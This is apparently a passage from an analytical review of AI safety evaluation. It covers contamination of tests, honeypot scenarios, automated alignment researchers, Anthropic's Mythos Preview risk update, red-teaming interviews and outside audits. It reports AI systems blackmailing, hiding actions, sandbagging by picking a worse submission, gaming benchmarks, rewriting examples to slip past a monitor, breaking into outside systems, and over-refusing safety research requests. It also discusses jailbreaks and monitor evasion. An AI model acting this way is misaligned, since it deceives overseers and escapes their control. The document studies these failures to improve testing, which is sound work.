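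Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on data similar to a test is risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They make an exception for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals). Training on the trick is sensible if the trick is the whole problem, but the honeypots were meant to reveal a much broader problem.

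Before using the advice data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The situations were still just as different from the honeypots, so that difference alone can't have made the data effective, and the experiments don't show that training data should be as different from the test as possible. The honeypot-like data did not go through the same rewriting, so it is unclear how much of the advice data's advantage came from its situations and how much from its answers.

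#### What "held out" meant

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, in the version on the company's main website, calls the honeypots "held out". The more technical post calls them "OOD" (out of distribution), meaning that they differ from the training data. The honeypots were new scenarios with the same structure as the honeypot-like training data, but they differed from the advice data in the whole situation. Anthropic had also finished the first stage of training for the models in these experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so the data for that stage could not have included the published scenario.

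The researchers compared many datasets by their honeypot results and reported the best ones, so the honeypots were not held out in the stricter sense defined earlier. Kutasov and colleagues describe their usual process as trying solutions until they find ones that generalise well to a held-out test. A fall from 22% to 1% is too large for this selection to explain, but small differences between the best datasets may not mean much. The broader assessment is more convincing because it was further from the training data, although Anthropic designed and ran that too.

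#### Training data further from the test

The researchers also tried data without dilemmas of this kind. They trained an early version of the model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on a small set of ordinary chats. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with the 22% above because they come from a different starting model and from the blackmail scenarios alone.

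A separate experiment used chats in which users asked for something harmful, and added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and more varied instructions, without changing the users' requests. Mixing these chats into the training improved honeypot results slightly faster than using plain chats. This supports the idea that the original training failed to carry over partly because it consisted only of simple chats.

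Anthropic warns that Opus 4.5's 0% on its honeypot tests does not guarantee the same result in other situations. In later work, Anthropic acknowledged substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but still found worrying behaviour in a wide range of other simulated settings, where agents altered records, hid a change to computer code or mislabelled a transcript. Re-running only the blackmail tests would not have revealed any of this. A model may also recognise honeypots as tests, and in the original study Claude misbehaved less when it said that it was being tested.

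### Automated researchers and ten kinds of failure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied the same question with AI agents in place of human researchers. Teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced one of ten kinds of failure in a small language model. These included deception, following hidden instructions and telling users what they want to hear. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores, and tried again.

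The researchers used three kinds of test, each further removed from training than the last. The first was a set of three to five public benchmarks on which the agents tried to improve the model's scores. The agents knew the benchmarks' names, but the rules barred them from using any test items, and a monitoring program checked their code. The second was another benchmark for the same failure, which the researchers hid from the agents. The third was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios, converses with the model under test, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful.

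Some of the hidden benchmarks were similar to the ones the agents were working on. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used other games from the same benchmark, and for privacy it was a section on a different law from a benchmark the agents already knew. For deception, it came from another dataset. The researchers also chose hidden tests to involve the same underlying problem, so a good result doesn't show that a fix for one form of deception works on others.

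The agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Because the researchers then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit with Petri, they treat it as a validation set. They treat Petri as the real test because they didn't use its results to choose anything. In the audits, the selected methods improved the model's behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. On deception, for instance, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 5.7, and on prompt injection from 8.7 to 2.1.

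#### One benchmark or several

The agents' methods carried over much less well when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. In prompt injection, a team working on a single benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

The researchers repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark and made progress on it. On benchmarks that a team hadn't worked on, the average change was close to zero, with one score rising and two falling.

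Chen and colleagues say that agents who never see a benchmark's items can't overfit to it. Their single-benchmark experiments show that this protection is limited, because the agents used the benchmark's name, its scores and published research to find methods that suited it and little else. Something similar happened to Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst.

The researchers rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On two of the three jailbreak benchmarks, the rejected methods had much higher safety scores than the accepted ones. On one of these, the rejected methods closed an average of 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the accepted methods. Without this check, the agents would have appeared to make far more progress.

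Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did about as well in the Petri audit as the best one, and a method near the bottom made the model worse than it was without training. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, and one of several explanations they offer is that a model can learn only a limited amount from the benchmarks. In another experiment, they made the agents look for more novel methods. Scores on the familiar benchmarks stayed the same or improved, but in the audits the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

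#### When the audit became the target

In some of the study's runs, Petri was no longer a separate test, because Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose among the methods it tried for improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. With about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But it had worked on improving that score for 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts. The result shows that an AI system can improve another model's performance in an audit, but not that the resulting model would do nearly as well as the released one in an audit Sonnet 5 had not used.

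Chen and colleagues also monitored the agents for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most involved re-running the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In ten cases, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. None of those ten methods reached the top three in its ranking. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem with honeypot-like data, but theirs was unintentional.

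The blog version of the study has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits "well-characterized." The narrower wording is more accurate because the method depends on already having good tests for the failure. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would last if a developer then trained the model extensively for other tasks.

### What explains the differences

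The table sorts the results by where the training carried over.

| Training | Carried over to | Did not carry over to |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | Trick questions by other people | Most other sets of ordinary questions |
| Attacks on Gemini | Old attacks with unfamiliar tools; some new attacks | The strongest new attacks through the calendar |
| Dilemmas like the honeypots | The honeypots | Anthropic's broader assessment |
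| Advice on dilemmas | The honeypots and the broader assessment | No failure to carry over reported |
| Methods chosen using one benchmark | Little beyond that benchmark | Other benchmarks for the same failure |
| Methods chosen using several benchmarks | A hidden benchmark and most audits | A few audits |

The most consistent evidence is for varying the training or the scores that guide it. Variety helped both the automated researchers and Claude, while the HarmBench defence described earlier, which trained against one type of attack, was weak against other types. A model that has to do well on several dissimilar tests has fewer ways to pass them without becoming safer.

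In the Claude experiments, training on transcripts in which the AI merely behaved well improved its behaviour only slightly, even on similar dilemmas, while training on transcripts in which it also gave good reasons helped much more. The benefit of including reasons may be specific to problems of judgement. The developers of Gemini wanted the model to ignore hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task, and it isn't obvious that a long ethical explanation would help with that.

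Differences between the tests also explain some of the results. For the same Gemini model, the training looked very successful against old attacks but much less so against new ones. The honeypots and fixed benchmarks did not change in response to the training, so their results can't show how well the fixes would work against someone who studied the new model and looked for a way around them. Petri comes closer to testing this because it generates scenarios and responds to the model's replies, but it does not use thousands of queries to perfect one attack.

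The advice data did better than the honeypot-like data, but its answers had also been edited more carefully, which makes the result weaker evidence about how different the training data should be from the test. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to edit both sets of answers in the same way, train on equal amounts of each, and compare the models in an audit that was not used to develop either dataset.

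## What developers and red teamers report about reuse of findings

Experiments show what can happen when a developer trains on its own tests, but not how often developers do it. The people who know are mostly those who build the models, and they share some of what they know in interviews and in the safety reports that companies publish with new models. A company wants its safety report to make the model look good, so its admissions deserve more weight than its assurances. Interviews are useful for learning how people work, but they can't measure how that work affects a model.

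### Four flagged prompts out of 328

According to Kaur's account of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic gave the model a held-out set of 328 prompts, and the evaluation rated four of its responses (1.2%) as more harmful than a stock refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, which is narrow enough to rule out frequent failure on prompts of this kind.

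The four are prompts, so the count does not show how often individual responses fail. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and Kaur points out that the card gives no figure for harmful responses, though it does mention that one of the four attacks disrupted the model in about half of its responses. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. If the flag depended on an average over the five, some bad responses may have gone uncounted. An ordinary user, who asks once, is exposed to the rate per response, while the rate per prompt matters more to an attacker who can ask five times.

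The label "held-out" doesn't by itself establish that Anthropic ignored the results when choosing which version to release, or that the prompts differed from the attacks used in training. The four cases show that Claude 2 rarely failed on one set of prompts, but readers can't apply the figure to anyone else's attacks without knowing where those prompts came from.

Most companies disclose less than this. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents for leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine gave the information needed to judge how much similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

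### Safety tests that run during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that more of the company's safety tests now run automatically during training, so that staff can watch the trends and "intervene as needed" before the final version is finished. This is sensible, because problems are easier to fix early, but it means that the final scores on those tests are no longer an independent check.

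Anthropic reports results from final or near-final model versions. On English-language requests that clearly broke its rules, Sonnet 4.5 responded harmlessly 99.29% of the time, compared with 98.22% for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.15% for Sonnet 4, but that difference was within the margin of error.

The rate of harmful responses fell from 1.78% to 0.71%. The new model may be that much safer, or its training may have suited these particular requests; the scores are consistent with either explanation. Anthropic says the tests are becoming saturated, meaning that models do too well on them for the tests to measure much. It still uses them to check that a new model hasn't become worse, and it has put more work into longer conversations and ambiguous requests. For the ambiguous requests, the company's policy experts reviewed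 an automated analysis of responses to hundreds of prompts, and their findings informed changes before release where necessary, so the same exercise served both assessment and training.

### Contamination and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April and revised three days later, assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic uses the model heavily for its own coding and research and has released it only to a small group of customers. The update concludes that the risk is very low but higher than for earlier models. That conclusion depends partly on tests of the model's behaviour, and a section titled "Risks of contamination or 'Goodharting'" considers whether training could have made those tests unreliable.

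Anthropic lists two familiar dangers: training on a test, and repeatedly adjusting the training in response to the test's results. A third comes from rewarding or penalising a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model trained this way might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning, which would make any test that relies on reading its reasoning less reliable, however different the test was from the training.

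Anthropic says it did not train directly on its audits or on the systems that monitor the model during training and use. It also says it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training. To keep public test sets out of the training data, it searched for canary strings, unique pieces of text that publishers put in a dataset so that developers can recognise and remove it. This works only if the publisher included a string and whoever copied the data kept it.

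The statement about near-copies applies to Mythos Preview. Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did train on scenarios built like the blackmail tests, as the previous section described.

#### How a finding becomes a fix

Anthropic acknowledges that test results still influence training indirectly. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, the company adds examples of the right behaviour in the same situations. If a model has found a way to earn a high score in training without doing the task, known as reward hacking, the company repairs the scoring or the exercise. For subtler problems, such as blackmail, it says it looks for the cause and applies a fix only when confident it has found the cause.

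In one of its examples, a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets meant to make agents safe. The imbalance had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. After showing that those features caused the refusals, staff corrected the imbalance without training on any requests about safety research. The fix for blackmail, which the previous section described, took several months. Anthropic has deliberately left some other behaviour alone, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the same analysis.

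The company compares its process to the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets. Audits and monitoring serve as the test set, so staff don't train on them or re-run them while developing a fix. When an audit or monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a simple, static test that recreates it and use that to try out fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source.

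This should slow overfitting a good deal, because the people who develop a fix learn that a problem exists but don't get a new audit score after each attempt. It doesn't prevent overfitting completely, because the company repairs the faults that earlier audits found before each new model is audited, and the fixed test that guides each repair is designed to resemble what the audit found. After several generations of models, an unchanged audit would probably be easier to pass than a new one that was originally just as hard.

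#### The behaviour that the tests missed

When Anthropic's staff began using early versions of Mythos Preview, the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases it seemed to hide what it had done. Anthropic responded by adding exercises to its reinforcement learning. These tempted the model to give itself extra permissions, destroy things to get round an obstacle or clean up, or go beyond what the user had asked for, and penalised it when it did. In some exercises, the harm had already happened at the start, and the model had to admit it and avoid making things worse.

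Anthropic says that it developed these exercises without checking them against any of its tests and designed them to differ from the tests. It also did not recreate the workplace settings where the trouble had occurred. The exercises gave no reward for completing the task, because a reward might have encouraged the model to misbehave more secretly. Anthropic infers that if later versions behaved better in similar workplace settings, they must have generalised from different material. All the severe incidents it observed involved early versions, which fits that account, but the section on contamination gives no failure rates from before and after the change.

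Anthropic says it saw the most worrying behaviour in the early pilot during complex internal use, not in its test suite. This supports its claim that the fix was not a response to test scores. It also means that a good result on that suite, even an uncontaminated one, is limited evidence of how the model acts at work. The company admits that it did not know how much risk the model posed when internal use began.

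#### A mistake in the training

Anthropic says it avoids training on chains of thought, but it found an error that exposed them to the scoring program in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected exercises involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

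Anthropic also selected some of the training transcripts, which came from previous models, using filters that could read the chain of thought. Those models had learned from transcripts of even earlier models, some of which had been under some pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer can therefore pass on the effects of an old training practice without repeating it.

Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected how well the model keeps secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic does not attribute the increase to the error, and a more capable model might have improved anyway.

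This evidence is among the most credible in the document because it is unflattering and an outsider could hardly have discovered it. It also shows that an ordinary software mistake can undermine a policy of keeping training and testing separate.

#### Fifty attempts against a monitor

Anthropic also ran an experiment that shows why it matters whether a developer trains against a monitor. It tested an important component of the system that monitors training for reward hacking. The component flagged about 90% of the reward hacking examples often enough that staff would have treated them as a severe problem. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the component reliably detected so that they would escape notice.

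With one attempt per example, the model reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every example still counted as severe. When the company allowed up to ten rounds of five attempts and let the model read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the examples fell below the severity threshold.

Anthropic considers the second version an unrealistically hard test of the monitor, because the company does not train models against the monitor. But a developer who did would give a model far more than fifty chances to learn what the monitor misses. If Anthropic's description of its training is accurate, the result with one attempt is the better guide to the monitor's reliability.

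#### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic concludes that the risk of contamination or overfitting is low. Its argument is plausible and unusually specific, but most of it describes the company's own procedures, which readers have to take on trust. The public version of the document omits some passages, including parts of the section on contamination, to protect intellectual property. Technical employees can read the full text. Some external reviewers will also read it, and the company will ask them whether the omissions are appropriate.

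The training data is also hard to inspect. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives Anthropic a zero on disclosure of its five largest sources of public data. The company says this information is proprietary. Outsiders would therefore have little to start from in looking for overlap between the training data and a public safety test.

Anthropic's account doesn't show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta do. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on Gemini, discussed in the previous section, is more informative in one way, because it gives separate success rates for old and new attacks, while Anthropic mostly asks readers to accept that its precautions worked.

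### Models that recognise tests

A test kept out of training can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic did not report one suite of tests in full for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised them as tests. Withholding a score that might have looked good was responsible, but it left readers without a measurement. One possible explanation is that Haiku 4.5's training on scenarios like the blackmail tests taught it what tests look like as well as how to behave in them.

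Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of evaluation awareness by finding the patterns of activity inside a model that represent the idea of being tested, suppressing them, and checking whether the model behaves differently. The company did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using honeypots and longer simulated conversations, and later with Mythos Preview. In Mythos Preview, suppressing the patterns modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, especially helping with misuse and following harmful instructions from whoever had set up the system. It had little effect on deception, power seeking or self-preservation. Anthropic says this was in line with previous models.

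The result is reassuring if the researchers suppressed the right patterns. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It also thinks Mythos Preview can probably tell that the hidden side tasks are tests, and it can't rule out that the model deliberately did badly on them. In one transcript from a test of research ability, the model had several submissions with unfairly good scores and chose a worse one to look less suspicious.

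Anthropic therefore relies mainly on monitoring its own staff's real use of the model, where there is no test for the model to detect. But everyday work is less varied and less hostile than a red team's attacks, so strange or extreme situations may never come up. The company still needs audits to cover those situations, and it has tried to make the audits more realistic. The AI system that conducts them can now give the model real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code and records of actual users' sessions. The company has not measured how much this helps.

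### How researchers reuse collections of attacks

Academic researchers also reuse red teaming data. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets of attacks on language models. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is much better evidence about academic research than about the companies that make the leading models.

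The researchers came across reuse even while recruiting interviewees. They searched for "red teaming" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and stopped after 100 results because many later ones duplicated datasets higher up the list.

People reused datasets to create new attacks and to train and evaluate models. Some had little choice, because few datasets existed when they started. Others picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it and they wanted a fair comparison. Fair comparison is a good reason to keep a test unchanged for years, but it also gives developers years to train on the test, deliberately or not.

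#### Inherited definitions of harm

Anyone who reuses a dataset adopts its makers' ideas about what is harmful, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely questioned those ideas. Two participants took harmful requests from AdvBench, the set of 520 attacks discussed earlier. Another used a classifier built from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of human attacks. The classifier in the Gopher study was also built from this collection.

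Another participant used an OpenAI moderation tool to select conversations, then kept only the prompts whose answers Llama Guard classified as harmful. Meta had trained the original Llama Guard on opening messages from Anthropic's 2022 red-team attacks. A new dataset can therefore depend on an old one without containing any of its prompts. If Llama Guard misses a kind of harm, a dataset filtered this way will tend to omit it too, and a model's results on that dataset will not reflect how the model handles that harm.

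Some participants changed the prompt sets they reused. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Another gave priority to illegal activity over fake news about celebrities, which he thought less serious. Such decisions may be reasonable, but they make results harder to compare, since two studies that name the same source may have used different prompts.

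The interviews also support Kaur's warning about counting similar prompts as independent trials. One participant said that BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions, mostly contained rewordings of the same actions. Another made a similar complaint about AdvBench.

#### Deciding whether an attack worked

Most participants relied at least partly on automated judges, because their datasets were too large for people to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. Another used three judges and found that a language model could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. A third complained that researchers adopt these judges without checking how well the judges perform.

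Some cases were difficult for any judge. A model might refuse at the start of an answer and then comply, or give bomb-making instructions that were entirely made up. An attack might work once and then fail. If a researcher saves attacks that an unreliable judge has approved, the judge's mistakes can end up in both the training data and the test.

Eight of the 22 participants also had people inspect at least some results, although most participants described no particular criteria for choosing which results to inspect. One participant lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged the harmful content that the research necessarily produced. Researchers outside the large companies often depend on such access, so a company's rules can affect which tests they finish.

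The qualities participants wanted in a dataset included coverage, variety and efficiency. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues do not report anyone raising the risk that a model had trained on the test prompts. The interviews were about other things, so this is weak evidence that people ignore the problem, but it suggests that they don't automatically think of it when describing a good dataset.

### Who limits the attacks and who receives the results

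The interviews that Ren and colleagues conducted in China give more detail about working for a company or a client. Several practitioners both attacked systems and helped to repair them. One safety researcher planned tests, simulated attacks, wrote a report and sent suggestions for improvement to the relevant departments. An engineer at a fashion company described splitting the attacks with colleagues, then working out where and how to fix the faults they found. In both cases the results went to the people who would change the product.

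Information also travelled from defenders to attackers. One university researcher said that red teamers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults that the training suggests, and become less creative. Ren and colleagues found that defenders who see the list of risks a red team plans to use often strengthen the system against those risks before testing starts. Even though nobody has yet trained the model on an attack, good results on the listed risks are then weaker evidence about how the system handles other risks.

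An outside expert who tested a government chatbot said a manager had told the team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have blocked any method described online. But a team that never tries those methods is only assuming that they were blocked. Ren and colleagues regard the instruction as a limit on the testing.

The same expert worked from a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and tried to make the chatbot produce them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those words. Such tests can show whether a system complies with a known rule, but they reveal little about harms the list leaves out, and a developer that has the list can easily prepare for it.

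#### Pressure to stop

Eleven participants said red teaming began only after the product had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes. One contractor said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In another project, on weather prediction software, attackers got into the system behind the product and paused its sensors. The defenders had no way to fix the weakness, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop.

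If managers prevent red teamers from trying some attacks, a published attack success rate could be accurate for the attacks that took place but would omit the others. Keeping the attacks out of the training data would not correct this. The developer would also be unable to train on the failures that the prevented attacks would have revealed.

Commercial firms had little reason to tell outsiders what they found. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant firm in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out. Two university researchers, by contrast, said red teamers in settings like theirs often reported findings directly to regulators.

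Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal introductions, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. The interviews therefore can't show how common these pressures are, in China or elsewhere. The keyword lists also partly reflect Chinese regulation, and no one tested whether the systems became less safe as a result of the pressures. The accounts do show how a client or manager can influence a result before anyone calculates a success rate, and a reader could not detect that influence from the rate itself.

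## What outside assessments have shown

Managers told some of the practitioners in China to stop an attack. Managers have less power over people outside the company, which is one reason to bring in outside assessors. In 2026, outside organisations examined several leading AI companies and, in at least one case, found weaknesses that the company had not fixed. But the companies kept a good deal of control over what the assessors could examine and what the public could read, and outsiders did not always check the fixes.

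*Audit Cards* (2025) draws on a survey of 28 earlier works to propose standard disclosures about such assessments under six headings: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. None covers fixes, so a reader who has checked the scope, pay, access and right to publish should also ask whether the developer used the findings to make fixes and who checked those fixes.

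### Checking, attacking and helping

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of third-party assessment. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work. In robustness assessment, they use their own methods, which may include attacking the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff for the developer's internal testing.

Outside assessors can try to replicate a result by re-running the developer's tests, sometimes with identical prompts and scoring. This can expose a coding error or a result that changes when someone slightly rewords a prompt, but it can't expose overfitting. In the invented example near the start, outsiders who repeated the first team's attacks on the retrained model would have confirmed the 0.2% figure and made it look more trustworthy.

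Outsiders reviewing a developer's methods could discover that a test overlaps with the model's training data if they asked what the model had trained on. The Forum wants reviewers to consider whether a test measures the right thing, what it leaves out and how it scores answers. But it also recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting sensitive material such as training data. A reviewer who can't see any of the training data has to take the developer's word that it doesn't overlap with the test.

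Adversarial testing avoids this difficulty if the outsiders write new attacks. The Forum considers it especially useful for showing residual risk from an attacker's point of view. The Forum suggests giving testers a list of known vulnerabilities so they don't spend time rediscovering them. That makes sense for a team looking for new failures, but it makes the team's success rate harder to interpret, since real attackers have no such list and will try old methods too. The Forum acknowledges that even expert teams can miss new attacks, and that the most dangerous ones may be discovered only after release.

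An outsider who supplements the internal team is helping the developer do its own testing. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity. It may be valuable, but it isn't an independent check just because the outsider works for another organisation.

The developer can also limit work that it calls independent. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it sets the scope of outside laboratories' work as open-ended testing, in which they apply their own methods to a particular capability.

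### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research are nonprofits that study the risks of AI systems acting against people's wishes. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each had one researcher at OpenAI examining the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents for misaligned behaviour. Soni and Mehraj, who reported on the pilot for Reuters that October, say the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

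The researchers had far more access than an outside tester who can only send prompts to a model. They could read how the monitoring system worked and ask questions of the people who built it. They found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, which is good evidence that such access is useful. It is much weaker evidence about how many remained, because two people could examine only so much in that time.

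OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they had been able to in some earlier work. They said they expected more transparency in future. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the pilot was meant to show what deep access for outsiders could look like, not to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

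OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their findings described an older system by the time the summary appeared.

The pilot therefore produced an outside assessment of the original system and a list of vulnerabilities to fix, but no outside assessment of the repaired system. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities, and it may well have, but neither its statement nor the public summary shows whether the patches would also stop slightly different exploits.

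Soni and Mehraj don't report who paid for the pilot or who chose the monitoring system as its subject. METR says elsewhere that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, so it probably received no ordinary fee for the pilot.

#### Different terms for the same evaluator

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under different terms from its work with the company earlier that year. It had access to the final version, a second version that it calls "railfree" and the model's unedited chain of thought. It also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. METR disclosed this in a note at the top of the post, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had asked for any changes.

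Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This gave readers more assurance than the later summary from OpenAI, which had no equivalent statement.

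METR had much the same funding and expertise in all three cases, but how independently it could publish changed with each agreement. Readers therefore need a description of the terms even when the assessor has a good reputation.

### Repeated attacks by the UK AI Security Institute

The pilot at OpenAI was a single exercise, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has attacked the safeguards of successive leading models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the Institute reported finding ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. In the clearest case of improvement, however, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The improvement varied by model and by type of misuse.

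This is better evidence of progress than a re-run of old attacks. The experts had presumably also become more skilled in the meantime, which would tend to shorten the search. However, the Institute shares findings with developers, who can use them to strengthen the safeguards before the next round, so the process is a break-fix cycle with an outside red team. Some of the extra hours may come from developers learning how this particular team works, and a team with different habits might get past the safeguards sooner.

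The results also indicate a minimum level of remaining risk. After several rounds of repair, skilled people given a working day could still expect to defeat some of the best safeguards. The Institute's figures can't show how many such people want to do harm, or how quickly a company would notice them trying. Its staff work for a government and don't need the companies' money, but they depend on the companies for early access to models and to details of the safeguards.

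### The case for evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, that is, secretly work against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026), it argues that external testers have usually become involved too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release.

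Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The problem arose long before the final version of the model, so testing that version could not have caught it. A model may be most dangerous while the company is using it internally, before outsiders have seen it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo adds that evaluation awareness limits what anyone can learn from testing the finished model.

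Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, could see more of this. They could also check whether the developer trained on its own tests, which Apollo doesn't emphasise. Anthropic's account of how it avoids contamination in Claude Mythos Preview rests mainly on procedures that the public can't inspect. Embedded evaluators could look for overlap directly if they had access to the training data, the test data and the records of which results influenced which changes.

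Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument about timing is still sound, because testing a finished model cannot prevent harm that an earlier version has already done.

People who work alongside a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do, or may avoid criticism that could end the arrangement. Dependence on access is also a problem for evaluators who aren't embedded. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Embedded evaluators have more to lose. They can also be drawn into fixing problems, since they are present when a problem appears and may know more about it than anyone else.

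Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) appeared a day later and is more cautious. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the developer ignores their findings when making decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This work is easier to keep separate from general advice. For example, an evaluator can test the claim that a monitor detects a certain behaviour and leave any redesign of the monitor to the developer.

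#### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Zvi Mowshowitz describes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and the table lists the main ones.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
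|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
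| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety; some findings also public |

Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can receive source code, training and test data, monitoring records, and model versions from different points in training. Transluce's assessment is especially relevant to contaminated tests because it will examine the tests themselves. In the planned second stage, Transluce is also due to receive information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

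The agreements cover different kinds of work. Apollo's team will judge safety claims for the public, while Goodfire's researchers will mostly help OpenAI find and correct problems. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI calls all four organisations independent assessors, but judgments about whether a repaired model is safe deserve more weight when they come from people who had no part in repairing it.

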